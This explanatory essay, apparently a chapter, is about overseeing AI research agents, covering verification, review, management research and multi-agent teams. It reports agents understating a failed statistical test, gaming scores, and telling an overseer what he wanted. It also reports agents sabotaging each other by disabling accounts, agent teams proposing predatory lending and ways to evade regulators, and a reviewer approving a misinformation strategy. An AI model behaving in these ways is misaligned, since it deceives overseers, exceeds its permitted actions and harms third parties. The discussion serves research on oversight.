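
| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| Code written by agents | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

The evidence is stronger for the fixed programs than for human attention, despite the paper's title. Across both rows, human approval reduced failures from 21 to 13 out of 40, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. Fixed programs reduced them from 23 to 11, or about 2.7 standard errors. It is unclear why the programs helped so much, since the experts attributed only one of the 72 unsupervised failures mainly to data processing or faulty code. Zhu and colleagues used a single model and did not record how long people spent on each approval.

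In one run, agents studied whether a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. This comparison works only if inflammation was following the same trend in both groups before the scheme began, and a fixed test showed clearly that it wasn't. In early drafts, the agents understated the problem and tried to rescue the analysis by restricting the sample. Later reviews gave the problem more weight, and the person supervising the agents eventually refused to approve the paper.

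### When a computer checks every step

In mathematics, a computer can check an entire argument if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. The people who maintain Lean and its library certified it as correct the next day, though nobody could have read it all in that time.

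*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

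Several checkers are necessary because a checker is a program and can contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that powerful models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unasked. Different people wrote the checkers used on the Riemann proof, in different programming languages, so the checkers are less likely to share a bug than two similar models are to miss the same error. Breitner's own checker also comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

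People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

A misstatement like this is easy for an expert to spot, but others are harder. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have checked all of them carefully. A correct proof can also prove something other than the result in the paper. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960,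 but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

A correct proof still needs to be explained. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI models, is unfinished and depends on thirteen statements it does not prove. Five days after the original release, Claude and a group at Anthropic shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study.

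### Research that only people can judge

Most research has no such checker. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the dangerous ones to delegate are those where human judgment is the only check and is systematically wrong.

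One reason is that developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice. Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 74 of the 100. If training eliminates the errors they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The research is now better, but reviewers who catch each kind at the same rate as before would find only 9 of the 26, or about a third. Passing review is then much weaker evidence that an error isn't there.

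Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent testing whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals might put the word "scheming" in the test file's name, which could let the model detect that it is being tested.

Science has always relied on fallible judgment and has corrected many of its errors later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible ether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields, but not for AI safety, where researchers may discover an error too late. Delegating a judgment is therefore riskier when later work is less likely to expose a mistake in time.

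In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is more hopeful. The essay distinguishes work aimed at raising a number, ordinary science that experiments can test, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith thinks people have been fairly good at judging ordinary science but poor at judging conceptual research. He proposes automating the experimental part of AI safety research first, then using those agents to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Companies in many other fields also need better ways to evaluate AI's work, so they have a reason to help.

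Carlsmith also notes that the agents only have to match top human experts, whose work people already evaluate. But we usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, and we may have less reason to think so of an agent.

The main disagreement is over how much of the experimental work is easy to judge, since even routine safety experiments involve judgment calls. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that training an agent on easier tasks is enough. Such training helps only if the agent's skill carries over to hard tasks, which is difficult to confirm when nobody can grade its work on them.

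One proposed check is to test agents on finished research projects that are too recent for the models to have seen. An overseer can do this on a small scale by giving an agent a question whose answer the laboratory knows but has not published. If the agent reaches the wrong conclusion and its report still convinces every reviewer, the test has exposed a weakness in the review as well as in the agent.

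### Signs that an agent needs a new direction

Checking can establish whether a result is right, but an agent can produce correct results that don't advance the research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a system in which six agents choose their own research directions. Every 50 rounds, each agent must review its work as if it were an outside expert. The review prompts cover failures that are common in the system. The table combines several of these failures with signs from earlier cases.

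| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps adjusting settings, but the result barely improves | The whole design rests on a wrong assumption | Ask what all the attempts have in common |
| It submits near-copies of the same work | The scoring rewards luck | Change the scoring |
| It calls a whole approach useless after one failed run | It hasn't found out why the run failed | Ask for the cause before accepting the conclusion |
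| It builds more and more diagnostic tools, or keeps confirming that a doubtful method fails | Easy work has replaced the question | Ask which result would answer the original question |
| A baseline or known case comes out wrong | The setup is faulty | Stop all runs that depend on it |

### Correcting the agent or starting again

The overseer can usually correct a single mistake, such as a wrong file or a missing run, in the same session. Starting a new session makes more sense when the agent has based many steps on a false assumption, because its earlier reasoning is still in the context window and it may keep checking new work against the old error, as Claude did with Schwartz's central formula.

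Suppose preparing a new session takes 20 minutes, while a failed correction wastes an hour. If the new session would avoid the error, restarting takes less time on average whenever the correction has more than a one-in-three chance of failing. The new session needs the corrected assumption in its brief and only those files that don't depend on the old assumption. Otherwise the new agent will read the previous agent's notes and may repeat the mistake.

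There is little evidence that a fresh session helps a model find errors in its own work. Song cites earlier work in which models became less accurate when they tried to correct their own answers within a conversation, without outside feedback. But in Song's experiment, Claude was not significantly better at finding errors in a fresh session than in the one where it had written the material. A fresh session may still help get rid of a bad plan, but it doesn't make the same model an independent reviewer.

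The wording of the overseer's questions also matters, because models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to want. If asked "Did you filter the test data by mistake?", an agent may confess to an error it didn't make. It is safer to ask the agent to list, in order, every step that changed the training or test messages, with the line of code for each. The overseer can then see whether the filter ran before the split. Similarly, asking for the accuracy on all 20,000 test messages is better than saying "Check that the gain is real", which invites a yes, because the accuracy could either support the gain or undermine it.

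An overseer who already knows what is wrong should say so plainly, as Schwartz did about Claude's description of the jets.

### Changing course too soon

Overseers and agents can also give up on a good idea too early. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being sound, a sound idea works on only 30% of attempts because it is hard to implement, and an unsound idea never works. After one failure, the chance that the idea is sound is still 41%. After three failures it is 26%, and after five it is 14%. If a sound idea would work 90% of the time, a single failure would reduce the chance to 9%. So before dropping an idea, the overseer should ask how often a good idea would fail in the same way.

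Station deals with this problem by making one agent a supervisor. Each of the other agents proposes a direction and commits to it for at least 60 rounds. The supervisor checks on most of them every ten rounds and rejects almost every request to change direction early, unless continuing is impossible, for instance because an essential software package is unavailable. The supervisor is not allowed to run experiments, suggest topics or give detailed technical advice.

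Du and Chung tested Station on the questions behind three published machine-learning papers, without giving the agents the papers' findings or internet access. Over 300 rounds, the agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Two other research systems, given the same questions and as much time for experiments, rediscovered 14% to 21%. The agents may have remembered some findings from training, especially those of the oldest paper, on which Station did best. But the other systems used the same or similar models, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

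That paper, which Chung co-wrote, also tested the agents with both the supervisor and the regular reviews removed. The share of findings they recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67 rounds to 55.5. The biggest losses were in findings that required the agents to build on their own earlier discoveries. This is decent evidence that persistence helps, but each version had only three runs, and removing both parts together makes it impossible to tell which one mattered.

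The reviews sometimes led agents to change what they studied. One agent had been studying how a game-playing program keeps track of fixed walls, which revealed little about whether the program plans ahead. After a review, it applied the same analysis to the boxes the program has to push, which did bear on the question. An overseer can often redirect an agent this way, by keeping the method and changing only what it is applied to, instead of abandoning a whole line of work.

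Making an agent persist is useful only if its question is worth the time. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 Station proposals that went beyond the paper's findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. Station's supervisor approves most first proposals and then holds agents to them, so it can keep an agent working on a poor question for 60 rounds. A person in charge would do better to question the proposal closely before the agent commits to it, and to agree then on what result would justify stopping early.

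## Where managing agents resembles managing researchers, and where it does not

Station's supervisor does much of what a good thesis adviser does, and other practices in the earlier cases also come from research groups. Advice from the literature on managing scientists may still fail with agents, because a practice that works with people may depend on something that isn't true of agents.

### What studies of scientists found

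In the 1960s, the social scientists Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews studied 1,300 scientists and engineers in 11 laboratories. They had colleagues judge each person's work over the previous five years and counted papers, patents and reports. Rensis Likert summarizes the results in a chapter of a NASA volume on managing technical staff. People who followed their own ideas tended to perform better. Of 36 correlations between independence and performance, 25 were positive and none were negative, though Pelz counted any correlation above 0.10 as positive, and a correlation of 0.10 is weak.

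Autonomy helped scientists in departments with moderate coordination, but in the most loosely coordinated departments the most autonomous people did badly, apparently because nothing forced them to face a challenge. Scientists also did well when their supervisor, colleagues and clients all had some say in their goals, as long as they could influence those people in return. *The Management of Scientific Manpower* similarly recommends frequent interaction with industrial scientists rather than close direction or complete autonomy.

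*The Drunkard's Search in Behavioral Science* (Farris, 1968) summarizes a study of section heads at a NASA research center that Andrews and George Farris published in 1967. The most innovative groups had leaders with high technical skill, moderate skill with people and low administrative skill. Groups with more freedom innovated more when their leaders lacked these skills, but under skilled leaders a group's freedom was unrelated to how much it innovated. Farris's moral was "if you lack the skills, don't meddle".

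The finding about technical skill fits the agent cases well, since Schwartz could redirect Claude only because he knew the physics. The advice not to meddle fits them less well. A NASA group could manage without a capable leader because its members could judge their own work. If an overseer who can't judge the work leaves an agent alone with it, there may be nobody on the project who can judge it.

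Most of these studies also report only correlations, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Farris describes an experiment in which he and Francis Lim told some leaders that their groups were highly productive. Those leaders then supervised less closely and seemed more supportive. So scientists may have more freedom because they perform well, instead of the other way round. *Autonomy, Gratification and R & D Outputs*, a study of 32 scientists who each worked on their own project, found that autonomy made no difference to output, although development scientists with more autonomy enjoyed their work more.

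### Delegating to someone who knows more

Principal–agent theory, which comes from economics, deals with delegation more generally. A "principal" hands a task to an "agent", which in this theory is usually a person or an organization. *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (Guston, 1996) applies the theory to publicly funded research, where the problem is how nonscientists can get scientists to do what citizens have decided on.

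The agent knows more about the task than the principal does, so if an experiment fails, for example, a government can't easily tell whether the cause was bad luck or poor work. According to *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, governments used to deal with this by trusting scientists, but have moved to "collaborative assurance", in which both sides help check that the research is honest and productive.

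The theory helps to separate two kinds of ignorance in an overseer, not knowing how to do the task and not knowing what the agent did. Schwartz knew the physics at least as well as Claude, but he didn't know that Claude had left the hard scale out of its uncertainty band. A funder can rarely get a full record of what a scientist did, but an overseer usually has the agent's trace. The second kind of ignorance is therefore much easier to remedy with a research agent, provided someone has time to read the trace.

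The theory is less helpful about incentives. It assumes that the agent has interests of its own, so the principal can offer more money or threaten to end the contract. A research agent has no salary or career, and the closest thing it has to payment is its score. A contractor paid for one measurable result may neglect everything else, and the agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues similarly raised their scores without solving the problem.

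### The case for using old lessons

In *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the best leaders of teams of humans and AI may still be those who understand traditional management. Their main example is Claude Research, an Anthropic feature in which a lead agent divides a question among several others that search for information. They draw four lessons from Anthropic's account of building it: delegate well, let agents try repeatedly, share information directly, and keep measuring performance.

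They point out that Anthropic's advice reads like a delegation manual, since it recommends giving each agent a clear objective, an output format, guidance on tools, and boundaries. They don't think the similarity requires agents to resemble people internally, because developers have trained models on human feedback and designed them to meet human expectations.

The advice is sensible, but most of it would apply to any work divided into parts. In Claude Research, for example, agents write their results to shared files so that the lead agent doesn't have to read and pass on everything. That would help whether or not agents behaved like people. Anthropic also attributes 80% of the performance differences between such systems to the amount of computing they use, so good delegation may have helped partly by letting the system use more computing.

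Anthropic also found that teams of agents are a poor fit for work where every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others. Agents can easily divide up a search for sources, but not a long derivation like Schwartz's. Schneier and Sanders accept that managing mixed teams will differ from managing people, and say that empathy doesn't apply to AIs, although an empathic manager's techniques do. That leaves open which techniques still work on agents that lack the human traits those techniques were developed for.

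### Trust, reputation and polish

A supervisor gives a student more freedom as the student proves reliable. This works because the student is the same person on each project, and because a student who can derive a new formula can usually get simple factors right. Claude did advanced calculus but struggled with factors of 2, so an agent's success at a hard task is weaker evidence than a student's that the easy parts are right.

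Reasons to trust or distrust an agent can also become outdated as soon as the developer replaces the model. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*.

However, an overseer can rebuild trust in an agent much faster than in a person. Testing a new version on 60 small tasks with known answers might take a day. A version that fails 5% of such tasks would pass all 60 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so a perfect result is decent evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but only for tasks of that kind.

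Trust between scientists and their supervisors is also mutual. The analysis *Attraction, Autonomy, and Reciprocity in the Scientist* finds that their working relationship depends on each recognizing the other's competence. A good student may tell a professor that a correction is wrong. But Schwartz found that Claude, under pressure, gave him the answer he seemed to want, so an overseer can't take an agent's agreement as confirmation.

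Scientists have a reputation to protect, and a fabricated result can end a career. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that agents have "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers what they did last time. Agents therefore have one less reason to be honest, but also less reason to hide mistakes. Many agents in the first laboratory of the 936-agent society publicly corrected their own claims, which people might do less readily if they could lose their jobs over it.

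Supervisors also rely on researchers to say "I don't know", because it shows them where to check the work. Claude didn't reliably say so even when Schwartz's standing instructions required it, so an overseer should not treat a lack of stated doubts as a sign that nothing is uncertain.

Polish in an agent's draft is misleading for a related reason. A student takes weeks to produce a tidy draft, so tidiness suggests that the student has spent time on the work. Suppose half of all drafts are sound, and students polish 80% of their sound drafts but only 20% of their flawed ones. A polished student draft then has an 80% chance of being sound. If an agent polishes 95% of its drafts whether they are sound or not, its polished drafts have only a 50% chance of being sound. Experienced supervisors may find this especially hard to get used to, because judging by polish has worked for them for years.

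### Correction, control and repeated work

Correcting a student takes time now but saves time later, because the student usually remembers the lesson and applies it to new cases. A model's weights normally don't change between runs, so a correction lasts only if someone writes it down in a file that will be loaded into the next session. Unlike a lesson taught to one student, a written rule reaches every copy of the agent at once. But the earlier evidence suggests that agents follow such rules unevenly, and a rule about one error may not prevent a similar one.

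Managers often avoid close control because it can make people lose interest in their work, although the evidence that autonomy raises people's output is mixed. None of the documented cases shows agents losing motivation this way, so an overseer who has the time can control an agent closely without worrying about its morale. There are still good reasons not to micromanage an agent, because doing so takes up the overseer's time and, as Wen and colleagues found, a rigid workflow can stop the agent from changing a bad plan.

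The effect of deadlines on researchers may not carry over to agents at all. *Time Pressure and Performance of Scientists and Engineers* followed roughly 100 scientists in a NASA laboratory for five years. Those who reported more time pressure at the start were later more useful to the laboratory, according to their colleagues (a correlation of 0.49). Being useful at the start hardly predicted later pressure (0.10), which makes it more likely that pressure helped, though the study wasn't an experiment. Scientists were less innovative and productive when the pressure was well above what they wanted.

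Urgency presumably helps human researchers by increasing their effort or focus, but an agent already works without stopping. Urgency may instead lead it to take shortcuts, such as evaluating on fewer samples. Having the harness enforce a compute limit seems safer than telling the agent to hurry.

The biggest practical difference may be that agents can repeat work more easily. Few supervisors would ask a student to redo a three-month calculation to see whether the answer came out the same, but an agent might do it in an afternoon. Schneier and Sanders describe a Microsoft system in which up to five teams of agents race to finish the same task. Five teams typically finished about twice as fast as one, at about twice the computing cost. That cost is roughly what one would expect, since five teams working for half as long do 2.5 times as much work.

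Repeating a task should therefore be routine with agents, although with people it is a sign that something has gone wrong. But repetition doesn't reveal errors that every copy of an agent makes, and a person still has to look into any disagreement between their results.

Some familiar practices do carry over well, with the changes in the table.

| Practice | Why it works with people | What changes with agents |
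|---|---|---|
| Starting with a problem whose answer is known | The student learns and gains confidence, and the supervisor sees what the student can do | Only the overseer learns, so it is worth repeating for each new version and each new kind of task |
| Keeping a notebook | People forget what they did and why | The agent forgets within hours, when the harness compacts its context, but the overseer can compare the notebook with a full trace |
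| Registering a plan in advance | It stops researchers from changing the hypothesis to fit the result | Software can freeze the plan before the run, though an agent can cheaply write a new plan after every failure |

### A team of copies

A research group is useful partly because its members think differently. Pelz found that scientists did somewhat better when their technical strategy differed from their colleagues'. They also did better when they and their colleagues shared sources of motivation, such as the technical literature. He concluded that good groups combine personal support with intellectual disagreement.

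Copies of one model disagree with each other much less. In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When researchers asked another group to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. Talking to each other didn't prevent this.

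Giving copies different information can make them more varied, but then they have to share it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that every agent knew favored the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favored the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

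Groups of people make the same mistake, but the remedy is easier with agents because one agent can read everyone's notes before deciding, if they fit in its context window. An overseer could give a fresh agent all the logs without the group's conclusion and ask it what conclusion the logs support.

Organization charts seem to matter less for agents than one would expect from human companies. Anthropic had teams of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game under three kinds of instruction. One told them to form teams, another specified which teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, and the third put a "CEO" agent in charge. The choice made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal the benefit of a better structure.

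The choice of model made a clearer difference. With 80 agents, older models proposed hundreds of code changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only with Claude Sonnet 5 did agents share files and still merge most of their changes. An overseer who sees few conflicts should therefore check whether the agents are cooperating or just working in separate files.

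Conflicting instructions are another risk. Two researchers given incompatible orders would probably complain to their manager, but agents may sabotage each other. Anthropic gave three agents access to the same server and told each to rewrite a program in a different language, without mentioning the others. All the models it tested began to sabotage the other agents' work, for example by disabling their accounts. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest. Telling each agent who else is working on the project and what to do about a conflict would be simpler than leaving them to settle it themselves.

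### When a team drops a constraint

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents are more careful than single agents, as a manager might expect of human teams because colleagues can object. It compared teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behavior. Ten tasks required consulting proposals and two required software. "Aligned" here mostly means keeping to the constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.

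On average, the teams achieved more of the business goal than single agents did and behaved less ethically. Shen and colleagues describe one task in which a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and automatically offering to refinance their loans. It also included plans to reduce attention from regulators.

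Single agents also refused more often, but this explains only about 22% of the difference in the consulting tasks. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical (0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent divided the task, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics, and constraints that nobody had written into a subtask tended to be lost. Agents that did raise concerns often had no effect, because the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers didn't help much either. In a task about recommending news, one agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation, and the agent reviewing the proposal approved it despite having built a more balanced system itself.

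None of these tasks is scientific research, but the first cause could easily affect research too. If a lead agent knows that the test messages must stay separate but tells another agent only to "clean the data", the other agent may not know that rule. An overseer can require the lead agent to copy the rules into every subtask, and can check the finished work against the original brief instead of relying on reviews of the parts.

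The effect depends heavily on the model, while changing the structure and size of the teams made little difference. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two OpenAI models didn't show the same general pattern. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini were less effective than single agents because they couldn't follow instructions such as the format for emails. Current models may do better, but the news task shows that an overseer can't infer that from tests of a single agent.

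### Who answers for the result

Calling an agent a "colleague" or "research assistant" makes it easy to overlook who is responsible for its work. Authorship normally brings both credit for the work and a duty to answer for it. Schwartz could credit Claude in the acknowledgments, but he still had to answer for the work himself. He notes that credit and responsibility are already separated for students, who are often authors of papers they don't fully understand, and that everyone knows the senior scientist is at fault when something is wrong.

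A student gradually takes on more of the responsibility for the work and can explain a choice to a critic years later, but the model that made an agent's choice may no longer be available by then. A newer model can only guess at the reasons from the records. A scientist who expects to answer for an agent's work therefore has to keep the trace, the brief and a record of the exact model version, and to understand the reasoning before publishing the work.

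Principal–agent theory also explains why a scientist can't transfer responsibility to a research agent along with the work. The scientist is the research agent's principal but also the funder's agent, and delegating part of the work doesn't change what the scientist owes the funder.

Adding agents can make it even less clear who is responsible. Shen and colleagues compare their reviewers' behavior to the diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group assumes that someone else will act. A paper that three agents wrote and two more approved still needs a person who can explain its main argument. If several people share the work, each could state which parts they checked and which they accepted from an agent without checking.

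### How new researchers learn

Agents are best at the kind of work that has traditionally trained researchers. Schwartz says that students learn largely through routine work, such as fitting curves and running statistical analyses, but that he was glad to hand it over.

For any single project, choosing an agent over a student is easy because the agent is much faster. But a student's project also trains a researcher, and much of that benefit goes to other laboratories and later projects. A supervisor who compares only the time to a finished paper overlooks this benefit.

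It could eventually affect oversight too. Schwartz spotted the wrong formula because he had spent years doing similar calculations, and the NASA groups innovated more under leaders with technical skill. New researchers who never do such work themselves may later be unable to tell when an agent has done it badly.

Some evidence from software supports this concern. McCombs School of Business' *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse* describes research based on interviews and simulations. Less experienced workers gained more from AI at first, but they were less able to spot "technical debt", meaning shortcuts that make later work harder. The researchers conclude that organizations with less experienced staff should rely on AI less. Such organizations would probably choose to rely on it more, because their staff see the largest immediate gains. The research doesn't measure how people's skills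 develop, and scientists may differ from software developers.

Pelz found that scientists in their first decade of work did well if they spent a few years on one main project, although young PhDs also did better if they avoided narrow specialization. Schwartz now runs four or five projects at once, moving between them to check outputs and send prompts. He says he learns a great deal this way, but he already had decades of experience. A student who started like this might see many results without ever struggling with one problem for long.

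Some of the tasks students traditionally do are not worth keeping. Few scientists need to learn how to adjust the labels on a plot by hand, and students who use agents can try more ideas and see more of them fail. But it is hard to know which tasks build judgment. A laboratory could have students derive a result or analyze a small dataset themselves before they see an agent's version, then explain every difference. It could also plant errors in agents' work and have students find them, which would train them for the checking they are likely to do in their jobs.

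These exercises take time that a laboratory could spend on papers, and nobody in the documented cases has tested them. A fair test would have to follow two groups of students, one doing this work by hand and one delegating it, and later count the errors each group finds in an agent's work on an unfamiliar problem. The results would take years, and the agents would have changed several times by then.
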